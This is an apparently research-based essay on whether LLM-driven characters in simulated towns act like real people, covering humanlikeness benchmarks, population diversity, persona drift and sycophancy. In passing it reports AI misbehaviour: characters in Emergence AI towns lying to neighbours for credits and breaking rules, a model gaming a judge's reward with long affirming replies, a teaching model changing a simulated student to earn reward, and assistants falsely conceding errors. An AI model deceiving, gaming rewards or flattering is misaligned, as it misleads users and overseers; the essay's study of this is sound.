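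Scores on *SimBench* correlated strongly (0.939) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This seems to contradict the customer-service results, where general ability was a poor predictor of humanlike behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored higher than the later Claude Opus 4. Only the GPT models became more humanlike as they became more capable.

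This is probably because the two tests require different skills. For *SimBench*, the chat models wrote down percentages, and a well-informed model can estimate how many people are rude to shop assistants. In the customer-service tasks, the model had to act like one of those people, which training to be a good assistant makes harder. Developers reward an assistant for being clear, complete, courteous and well informed, whereas a customer forgets the order number, answers in two words and gets annoyed. Naous and colleagues (2025) also found that better assistants don't make better simulators, and too much knowledge was one of the signs that helped Turing-test judges identify programs.

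A town's software could use the base model to estimate what share of people would forgive Ada, draw one reaction at random with those odds, and add an instruction to Isabella's prompt to act on it. If the estimate was good, the learner would meet roughly the right mix of forgiveness and anger over many broken promises. None of these studies tested this, and Isabella would still have to express her anger the way a person would.

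### Training on what people actually said

The alternative is to change the model itself, which works fairly well for questionnaires. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than the much larger Claude's. The training data included other people's answers to the same questions it was tested on, which helps considerably. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on individual people's responses in experiments. On studies not used in its training, it matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the model it started from.

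Conversation has been harder to imitate. Naous and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, UserLM, on human conversations to write like a user instead of an assistant. Among the 31 simulators in the customer-service tasks, it scored only 61.7, although its reactions to errors were among the most humanlike, at 80.0. It packed nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes into each turn as people did, and it expressed certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of the customer. The researchers think it struggled to follow complicated instructions about whom to play. A model playing a villager with a persona, a past and a plan for the day would have even more instructions to follow.

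The training target also matters. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to supply the next line of everyday conversations that people had written. In one version, a judge model rewarded Qwen's line for having the same meaning and including the same information as the real one. In the other, Qwen learned to give the real line a higher probability. They ran both versions with and without letting Qwen write out its thoughts first.

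For thoughts, the second version maximises

average over thoughts z of log p(y | x, z)

Here x is the conversation so far, y is what the person said next, and z is a thought that the model generates in between. A thought earns a reward if it makes y more probable. For instance, the thought that the speaker is a worried mother makes an offer to take the child to the doctor more likely.

Two people then compared the models' lines with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural one:

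| Training | Log-probability of the real line | Preferred to the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with thoughts | −10.2 | 0% |
| Predicting the real line | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Predicting the real line, with thoughts | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, as is usual, the untrained model gave each token of the real line a probability of about 3%. The best version raised this to 29%, while training with the judge's reward and with thoughts reduced it to less than 0.01%. The judge's scores still kept rising, because the model had learned to write long, accommodating replies full of unnecessary affirmations. These replies never beat a real person's line.

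The judge was a 3-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes, though Gandhi and colleagues tried many scoring instructions without success. The test used only 100 conversations, too few to show that thoughts improved the second version in people's judgment. The real lines came from a collection written to reflect daily life, so they are probably tidier than speech. Even so, the experiment gives a clear reason to train characters on what people said instead of on a judge's opinion of how people talk.

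*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published a few months later, still relies on a judge, but the judge explains its scores. After the model attempts a task, the judge returns a score and a written critique, for example that a seller kept repeating dismissive remarks. The model then tries again with the critique in its prompt. Training uses both attempts, so that the model gradually does better without a critique. The researchers compare this to a parent telling a child "that was rude". Ada could learn from Isabella's complaints in the same way.

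Training on ten tasks raised the average score of DITTO, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 0.533 to 0.726. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.678, and GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 0.663. On one test of writing a user's messages, DITTO's score rose from 0.469 to 0.930.

Some of these tasks don't measure likeness to people. Three are puzzles about who knows or believes what, and solving them more reliably than most people doesn't make a character more human. Another uses the SOTOPIA scores, which measure social success. On several other tasks, a judge model assessed the results, usually the same GPT-5-nano that had supplied the training feedback, and the main results include no human ratings. Given what happened to Gandhi's model, a high score from the judge that supplied the training feedback is weak evidence. The gains on multiple-choice tasks are more convincing because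 those tasks have fixed answers. DITTO improved from 0.67 to 0.80 at predicting the decisions of characters in novels, and from 0.43 to 0.61 at picking out the reply that matched a particular person's way of writing. Each task has 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gains are larger.

### Minutes of text between strangers

The games in the 2025 Turing test had a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The 3,000 hours of conversation that Byrnes considers would fill 36,000 five-minute sessions, and a character's habit that a judge overlooks in one session could become very familiar over thousands. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, points to signs that experienced judges are better at spotting a machine. The evidence is mixed, since practice made a difference among the online workers in the 2025 test but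 not among the students.

All the conversations were also in writing, so a character whose messages pass for a person's might still use the wrong tone of voice when it is upset, or make eye contact at the wrong moment. *SimBench* has only one turn, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a group's answers leaves out the dynamics of interaction.

The judges were strangers to the people and programs they questioned, and the customers would never deal with the same agent again. Nobody in these tests had a reputation to lose, a favour to return or an old quarrel to bring up. The tests therefore don't show whether Isabella reacts as a person would when she learns, a week later, that Ada lied about being ill. To find out, researchers would have to put real people through the same friendship and lie, and compare their reactions with hers.

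## Are the characters varied enough?

Even if Isabella reacted to Ada's lie exactly as some real person would, the town could still mislead Ada, because the other 24 characters might all react the same way. A population of characters has to match people both on average and in how much individuals vary, but researchers check the average more often.

### The right average with too little spread

In one guessing game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random, and so to average 50, picks 33. Many people also pick 50, or 66, which is two-thirds of the highest possible number. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4's guesses with people's. GPT-4 favoured the same three numbers, but it picked other numbers much less often than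 people did. Someone who had practised only against GPT-4 would know the popular guesses but be unprepared for a player who picks 12 or 90.

The paper also reviews 21 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people. Fourteen compared their results with human data or published findings, and all 14 checked the average. Only nine checked the spread, and most of those found that the models varied less than people. None claimed to have matched the human spread.

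Too little variation can also distort what opinions appear to depend on. Wu, Peng and colleagues cite work by Bisbee and colleagues in which ChatGPT's simulated answers came close to the average opinions in a large U.S. election survey but varied much less. When Bisbee's group analysed what people's opinions depended on, the simulated data sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from the real data.

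Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models flatten identity groups, meaning that simulated members of a group resemble one another more than real members do. If every retired farmer in Ada's town had much the same views, she could infer more about someone from knowing they were a retired farmer than she could in reality. She could learn to stereotype by learning accurately from the people around her.

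### Do different models give the same answers?

Designers could run different characters on different base models, but this helps only if the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as writing a motto for a self-help page. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. They then measured how close the answers were in meaning using embeddings, which Smallville's memory search also uses.

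When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models still had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers to the same requests would be, and Jiang and colleagues didn't collect answers from people. Their only reference point was pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They found that 20–32% of pairs that expressed different ideas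 in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the convergence. Jiang and colleagues now state that their reference point isn't a matched baseline.

The two teams also disagree about the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers of 25 models formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the weaver, in 13.6%, was less common than the sculptor or the pickpocket. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People might favour the river too, as an old cliché, but neither team asked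 them.

Neither paper tests characters directly, because the models had no personas or memories. The results are most relevant to behavior that a persona doesn't specify. If nothing in the descriptions of Tom, Maria and Isabella suggests how they would comfort a friend, they may well all do it the same way.

### How preference training narrows a model

One likely cause is preference training, which is often part of instruction tuning. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier version. In the standard formulation, training aims for

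new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the model is equally likely to write a forgiving or an annoyed reply to a broken promise, and that 60% of raters prefer the forgiving one. The usual kind of reward model would give the two replies scores that differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model forgives 60% of the time, in line with the raters. If β is 0.1, it forgives 98% of the time. Training can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity among characters. The raters were also choosing the better answer from an assistant, which may differ from what they would have said to a friend who let them down.

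Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and found that reward models and judge models matched the human ratings less well on answers the raters disagreed about. A judge model that estimates what each villager thinks of Ada might therefore give them all roughly the same opinion, even if their personas differ.

There is still little direct evidence that this training reduces the variety of simulated people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which a small Qwen model played people who wanted help with writing. The model behaved more like real users before post-training, the stage that turns it into a chat model, than afterwards. But post-training usually combines several methods, and the test doesn't separate their effects. The result is consistent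 with the *SimBench* finding that instruction tuning made predictions worse on questions on which people disagree.

Wu, Peng and colleagues argue that the problem starts earlier, when a model first learns to predict text, because this training rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. That is less convincing, because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare expressions. More plausibly, the training text underrepresents some kinds of people because they write far less than others.

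### Five towns that differed only in base model

A whole town can take on the habits of its base model. The company Emergence AI ran five towns of ten characters for 15 days each, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. The characters had to earn energy to survive and could vote on proposals at the town hall. They could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. The company's first report, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, published in May 2026, gives these results:

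| Base model | Crimes | Characters alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183, in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

In the Claude town, 98% of the 332 votes cast over 15 days were in favour, which Emergence AI itself describes as a rubber-stamp dynamic. The town also had 18 confirmed cases of deception, more than any other. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's later paper, identified them by checking the characters' statements against the record of who owned what. Typically, a character that still had credits told its neighbours that it had run out and would shut down unless they sent some.

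Both accounts say that the company ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and both report one representative run per town. They say that the exact figures varied between runs but the general outcome didn't. For the mixed town, the paper reports 237 crimes and the other account reports 352, and neither explains the difference.

If the outcomes were as stable as the company says, the experiment is good evidence that changing the base model alone can turn an orderly town into a violent one. It can't show how much crime to expect from another Gemini town, or which part of a model's training is responsible. The ten characters in a town also aren't independent tests, because one punch can start a feud that involves everyone. Akkil and colleagues say their results support neither rankings of the models nor causal claims about them. They used the developers' cheaper models,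 and newer versions may behave differently. They released their logs, so others can check the counts, but nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

Simpler experiments also suggest that habits depend on the model. Wu, Peng and colleagues describe a study by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2 played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and kept cooperating with partners who betrayed it up to 30% of the time. Llama 3 was markedly more exploitative. Upgrading a town's base model halfway through Ada's upbringing might therefore change the moral character of everyone she knew.

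### When shared habits look like human nature

If Ada grew up in the Claude town, she would learn that proposals pass, whereas in the Gemini town she would learn that neighbours commit arson. Nothing in either town would contradict the lesson, so she would mistake a habit of one base model for a general fact about people. She would also have little reason to get to know people as individuals. Reinforcement learning rewards attention to a difference only when it affects the outcome, and if everyone accepts the same apology, she gains no reward from adapting it to the listener.

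Adding more characters helps less than one might expect. Suppose that Ada estimates how angry people get about a broken promise by averaging over n characters. Each character differs from the human average for two reasons. One is a quirk of the base model, which all the characters share, and the other is individual. Let r be the correlation between any two characters, which here equals the share of the variance that comes from the common quirk. The correlation makes the variance of Ada's average 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be with independent characters, so for this purpose her n characters are worth only

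effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Characters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the 25 characters count as about three independent people. A town of 1,000 would count as only slightly more, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 3.3 here. If Ada treated her 25 neighbours as independent, she would underestimate her margin of error by a factor of almost three. Talking to them for longer would teach her more about each of them, but it wouldn't remove the quirk they share.

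The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the real figure would differ between habits. Characters might have almost independent tastes in music, since a persona can easily specify them, but end conversations in nearly the same way.

### More varied personas

Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more diverse by the usual measures, so the narrowness isn't entirely fixed. In a town, the persona is the natural part of the prompt to vary. But varied personas don't guarantee varied behaviour. In an evacuation simulation that Wu, Peng and colleagues cite, personas produced some differences between groups, yet individual characters took surprisingly similar paths.

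In *Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind study, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) automated the search for better personas. Each generator is a program that takes a short description of a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a few dimensions on which people might differ. It first assigns each persona a position on these dimensions, then fills in the details of their life.

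The researchers started with three simple persona generators. They had each generator write 25 personas for each setting, turned these into Concordia characters, and gave the characters questionnaires. They scored each generator on six measures of diversity, including how much of the range of possible answers the characters covered. A system called AlphaEvolve then used a language model to rewrite the generators' code over 500 rounds, keeping the versions that scored best. The score did not reward matching a real population.

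The resulting generators nevertheless matched real people better than the alternatives did. Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people who had taken a standard personality test, which they hadn't used during the search:

| Source of the personas | Share of the human range covered |
|---|---|
| A name and nothing else | 28.1% |
| Concordia's default generator, which invents formative memories | 44.0% |
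| Personas based on U.S. population statistics | 51.5% |
| A generator that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity | 54.1% |
| The best evolved generator | 62.9% |

Nearly all of the evolved personas (98%) fell within the range of the human answers, so their variety didn't come from unrealistic characters. They also varied more in a scene where a distracted driver had badly damaged the character's car. Some got openly frustrated, while characters from the other generators stayed polite and cooperative.

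Even the best generator missed more than a third of the human range. Apart from a few short scenes like the car crash, the tests were questionnaires, and the software reset each character's memory after every question, so the results can't show whether the personas would still behave differently from one another after a month in the same village. Other language models judged 93–99% of the personas realistic, but they may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the personas. A generator also varies the characters only along the dimensions it is given. If nobody includes how people end conversations, the characters will end them the way the base model usually does.

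A generator that spreads people evenly across the whole range makes extreme characters far too common. Paglieri and colleagues point out that designers can resample the population afterwards to match any target, but to do that for Ada's town, the designers would need to know how common each sort of person is. A reasonable compromise might be to give Ada mostly ordinary neighbours and use the full range for occasional visitors, so that she meets swindlers and cranks without coming to expect them everywhere.

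### Mixing base models

Mehri and colleagues tested whether a combination of models behaves more like real people than one model alone. They took 10,000 real conversations in which people asked a chatbot for help, half with code and half with writing, and had 24 user simulators pursue the same goals with an AI assistant. A language model described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests, gave information and responded. The researchers embedded the descriptions, grouped them into 500 clusters, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster.

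They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 0.297 | 0.545 |
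| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mixed | 0.346 | 0.572 |

In the mixtures, the software picked one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.4 gave a better result than either alone, because each supplied some behaviour that the other lacked. The improvement was small, closing about 9% of the gap between Gemini's score and the score for other real users on coding, and less than 2% on writing. Gemma and Claude Haiku behaved too similarly to complement each other, and mixing them gave a worse result than Gemma alone.

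Many of the simulators closely resembled one another. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, while no simulator's divergence from real users was below 0.24. The simulators may also share some gaps, which mixing simulators can't fill. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced the terse, businesslike messages that real users send, and it added too many thanks, greetings and farewells. The customer-service comparison with 451 people showed a similar excess of politeness. UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages, was the least like the other simulators, so a fine-tuned simulator may add more variety to a town than another chat model would.

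The effective number gives a rough estimate of how much mixing base models could help. Suppose Ada's 25 neighbours run on five base models, with five characters on each, and characters with the same base model still have a correlation of 0.3. If characters with different base models were independent, the town would count as about 11 people instead of three. If they had a correlation of 0.2 because the models share many habits, the town would count as only four.

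Mixing can also change how each model's characters behave. Akkil and colleagues found that Grok characters broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in an all-Grok town, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude characters committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one. Two of the three Gemini characters committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count, while the third committed three. With so few characters, some of these differences may be due to chance. But they suggest that designers can't predict how a mixed town will behave by combining results from single-model towns, and that two characters with the same base model can behave very differently.

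In a mixed town, Ada might also learn to expect five kinds of people, one for each base model. Base models have recognisable styles, so she could identify the model from a few sentences and treat the character accordingly, which would be useless with people. The characters that designers keep back for testing should therefore run on a base model she never met in training, preferably the one least like the others. If she did much worse with them, she would have learned the habits of particular models. A good result would be harder to interpret, because the new model might share those habits.

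## Do the characters stay the same person over time?

Differences between neighbours are useful to Ada only if each neighbour stays recognisable, because trust, attachment and reputation depend on predicting a particular person. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about social simulations. Trust, negotiation and group dynamics develop over many interactions, so if the characters change unpredictably, the results may reflect the model's inconsistency rather than social processes.

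Predictable shifts can be worse, because a learner can exploit them. If Isabella becomes milder the longer a conversation lasts, whatever Ada says, Ada may learn to keep her talking instead of apologising. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar case from earlier work, in which a simulated student was easily persuaded to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. The teaching model could therefore earn reward by changing the student instead of teaching better.

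### Three kinds of consistency

A character can contradict its persona, its earlier statements or its behaviour. Suppose Isabella's persona describes her as blunt and doesn't mention her family. If she flatters a rude customer, she contradicts the persona. If she says on Monday that she is an only child and on Tuesday mentions a brother, both statements are consistent with the persona, but they contradict each other. If she insists that she never forgives a lie and then forgives Ada for lying, her behaviour contradicts what she said.

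Abdulhai and colleagues measure the first two with a judge model J, which returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't:

prompt-to-line = average over lines t of J(persona, line t)

line-to-line = average over lines t after the first of [minimum over earlier lines i of J(line i, line t)]

Because of the minimum, a line fails if it conflicts with even one earlier line. One such failure in ten lines gives a line-to-line score of 8/9, or about 0.89. Another measure, Q&A consistency, uses questions about the persona, such as whether a socially anxious patient likes crowds. After each line, the judge checks whether the conversation so far still implies the right answer. This can detect a gradual change that isn't apparent from any single line.

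The judge agreed with human raters on prompt-to-line consistency 75–90% of the time, depending on the task, while pairs of humans agreed 71–75% of the time. The judge and the humans agreed only half the time on Q&A consistency in casual conversation, so that measure is less trustworthy.

Three small models each played three roles. Line-to-line consistency, which measures whether a model avoids contradicting itself, was at least 0.90 in seven of the nine combinations, but prompt-to-line consistency, which measures whether it stays in character, reached that level in only one.

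### How a persona fades

Researchers noticed early that chatbots can drift from their assigned personas. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as to answer in French or to be full of joy. Within eight rounds, Llama 2 was following its own instruction less and starting to follow its partner's. The researchers suspected attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it writes each new word. The total weight on the instruction stayed level during a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next, which makes attention a plausible but unproven cause.

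Newer models drift too. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. They chose ADHD because a standard questionnaire lists symptoms that an observer can rate. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest part of the conversation, for a total between 0 and 54. In some conversations, the software also inserted extra text before certain replies:

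| Inserted text | Score after 4 messages | Score after 28 messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder of the persona | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole persona again | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Instructions about the behaviours that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Repeating the persona helped briefly. On average, scores rose slightly over stretches with a repeat and fell by about 5 points over stretches without one, although those include the steep decline at the start. The specific instructions worked best, but the model that wrote them had access to the judges' rating of each symptom. The instructions may therefore have steered the student toward what the judges were rating, as well as restoring its character.

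The drop from 27.5 to 7.6 may exaggerate the problem, because there were no real students for comparison, and a real person with ADHD might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation has moved on. Still, the researchers left out simulated students with few symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. In a simulated town, the disorganised and difficult characters would probably drift first, while the calm, competent ones stayed much the same.

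### Towards the assistant, and away from it

Characters seem to drift towards how the base model behaves without a persona. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played eight characters from film and television for over 100 rounds. The characters' personality scores moved away from the intended ones and towards those of the same model without a persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the model without a persona fell by 41%. After 102 rounds, the vampire Lestat told a user that he was a safe and helpful AI assistant. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted, and none of the models had filled its context window.

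Characters also lost their personas faster when users gave them tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, than when users asked them about their lives. If Ada treats a neighbour as a source of favours, the neighbour might therefore start acting like an assistant sooner than if she gets to know the neighbour.

Characters with the same base model also share a default, so they become more alike as they drift towards it. Suppose Isabella forgives 20% of broken promises and Tom forgives 80%, while the plain model would forgive 90%. If both have moved four-fifths of the way towards the default, Isabella forgives 76% and Tom 88%. Ada would then need more than 20 times as many broken promises to tell which was stricter.

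The default character can drift as well. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its research partners, examined the internal activity of three open models. The researchers had each model answer the same questions as itself and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction. A reply's position along this direction shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

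The models stayed in the assistant's usual range during conversations of up to 15 turns about coding or writing. They moved well outside it when a simulated user revealed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, because the content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. They measured departures from the assistant, not from an assigned character. If assigned characters work the same way, Ada's last remark partly determines how far Isabella departs from her character when she replies.

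Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold the assistant in place:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the assistant direction and τ is the lowest position allowed. If h·v falls below τ, the formula adds back the difference; otherwise it changes nothing. The method stabilised the models in the kinds of conversation that had made them drift. A designer with access to a base model's internals could try it with a direction for Isabella's bluntness, but the study tested it only with the assistant direction.

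### Training a character to stay in role

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to play a casual conversation partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient seeking help with a condition such as depression. Simulated patients tend to recover after a few kind sentences, which would teach a learner that comforting people is easy. Reinforcement learning used the judge's prompt-to-line score for each line as a reward, making high-scoring lines more likely.

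Consistency rose by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. If the model started from the scores that the researchers report for it before training (0.62, 0.82 and 0.66), it reached about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The paper's abstract says that inconsistency, a different quantity, fell by over 55%, but on these figures the fall would be larger. Consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns, and the method did better than imitating examples.

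The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the reward and the main test relied on the same kind of judge score, and people checked only ten of the trained model's conversations. A model could also earn the reward by bringing up its persona in every line. For example, a patient who mentions her anxiety in each reply is consistent, but few real patients talk that way.

### What characters say about themselves

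None of this training deals with the gap between words and actions. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues looked for a related gap by having seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms for 18 turns. Each character filled in a questionnaire about itself, and judge models used the observer's version to rate its side of the conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings of characters with severe symptoms rose by 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, while the judges' ratings fell by 3.5 points. The judges' ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges rated everything the character had said so far, so its latest behaviour had probably changed more than these figures show.

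*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour in tasks. Models' self-reported traits didn't reliably predict their behaviour. Giving a model a persona changed its self-reports in the intended direction, but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour.

This weakens some of the evidence that better personas make a town more varied, since most of that evidence comes from questionnaires. It also affects an approval reward based on what Isabella says she feels about Ada, because she may keep describing herself as hurt, as her persona requires, long after she has gone back to treating Ada like any other customer.

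Designers could test for this before Ada arrives. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) tests whether a model playing a particular person can predict how much money that person will send over several rounds of a game. In each round, one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. The same test would work with promises, favours or secrets.

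### What memory can repair

Written memory works best for keeping characters from contradicting their earlier statements. If Isabella's memory stream records that she is an only child, and the software retrieves that entry when someone asks about her family, she is unlikely to invent a brother. The stream also lets her remember Ada's promises from one conversation to the next.

A town's software can also avoid some drift by starting each conversation with a fresh prompt. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues started the same personas thousands of times, and unexplained differences between runs accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the judges' ratings. That share is low partly because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, which increased the total variation. Still, a character seems to begin each conversation as roughly the same person.

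During a conversation, though, lack of information isn't the main problem. The ADHD students had their full persona in the prompt throughout, and characters in the earlier study could still describe themselves accurately while their behaviour faded. Shortening the history may not help either. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied much longer coding sessions than Lu and colleagues did and found that many models drifted from their usual assistant persona. Replacing the history with a shorter version didn't reliably restore that persona.

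Memory can even make drift permanent. If Isabella behaves like a patient assistant for an afternoon, the software stores what she said, and her next reflection may describe her as a patient person. That description then goes into the next morning's prompt. Isabella picked up her interest in literature in Smallville in much the same way.

### People change too

Perfect consistency would also be unrealistic. People are short-tempered when tired, and many mellow or grow bitter over the years. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as fixed and may penalise a justified change of mind. A learner trained with perfectly consistent characters might expect an apology that worked once to work every time, or give up on anyone who had once rejected it.

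The learner needs characters whose behavior changes for reasons it could discover. If Isabella is curt because the café flooded, Ada can ask what happened and learn to wait, but if the software just sampled an unlikely word, Ada has nothing to learn. Designers could give each character a mood that depends on sleep, money and recent events, and let its more permanent traits change slowly.

In an early experiment of this kind, *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 25 characters a fixed profile and a second profile that the character could rewrite when reflecting on its memories. The characters, who ranged from helpful to ruthless, competed for water. Across nine runs, they added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

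How quickly the characters changed depended partly on how much new experience the software required before they reflected. In separate 40-step runs, five characters revised their profiles when the threshold was low, and only one did when it was nearly four times as high. All the characters ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers can't yet tell whether the revisions came from the scarcity of water, the prompt that asked characters whether they had changed, or the model's training as an assistant. For example, a ruthless character that develops scruples might be growing, or just drifting back to the model's assistant persona. A character may also revise its profile without changing its behaviour.

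### Beliefs that can change for a reason

*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues for giving characters explicit beliefs that they can revise. The software would store what Isabella believes about Ada, how sure she is and what evidence she has, separately from her persona and conversations. Anyone could then check whether a change in her attitude followed from an event.

A hypothetical rule for trust shows how this might work. Suppose that Isabella starts out 80% sure that Ada is reliable. She assumes that reliable people break one promise in ten and unreliable people break half of theirs. By Bayes' rule, one broken promise lowers her confidence to

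0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 44%

A second lowers it to 14%, and if Ada then keeps a promise, it rises only to 22%. Ada would learn that trust is easier to lose than to regain, and that Isabella changes her mind for a reason. A more forgiving character could start with different assumptions. Ordinary code could do the calculation, as it does for money in Concordia.

Some systems already store beliefs. The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) describes an agent called Agent-Pro that turns its memories of dealing with others into written beliefs and uses them to choose its next action. Leaving the language model to revise its beliefs may be less reliable. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) describes a 2023 rock-paper-scissors experiment in which models failed to refine their beliefs even when the opponent followed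 a simple pattern, though current models may do better.

Even when the software stores a character's beliefs explicitly, the character's actions may not match them, because the base model still has to act on what is stored. If Isabella's trust in Ada is 14% but she still hands Ada the keys to the café, Ada learns that breaking promises has no consequences.

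## Are the characters too agreeable, and what would an agent learn from that?

Isabella might hand over the keys simply because chat models tend to give way to the person they are talking to. Researchers use the term sycophancy for when a model agrees, flatters or backs down where a frank person would not. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports it in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The assistants also gave a poem or an argument more praise if the user claimed to have written it. If Isabella also backed down when challenged, Ada could deny having promised to help with the decorations, and Isabella would apologise for the misunderstanding.

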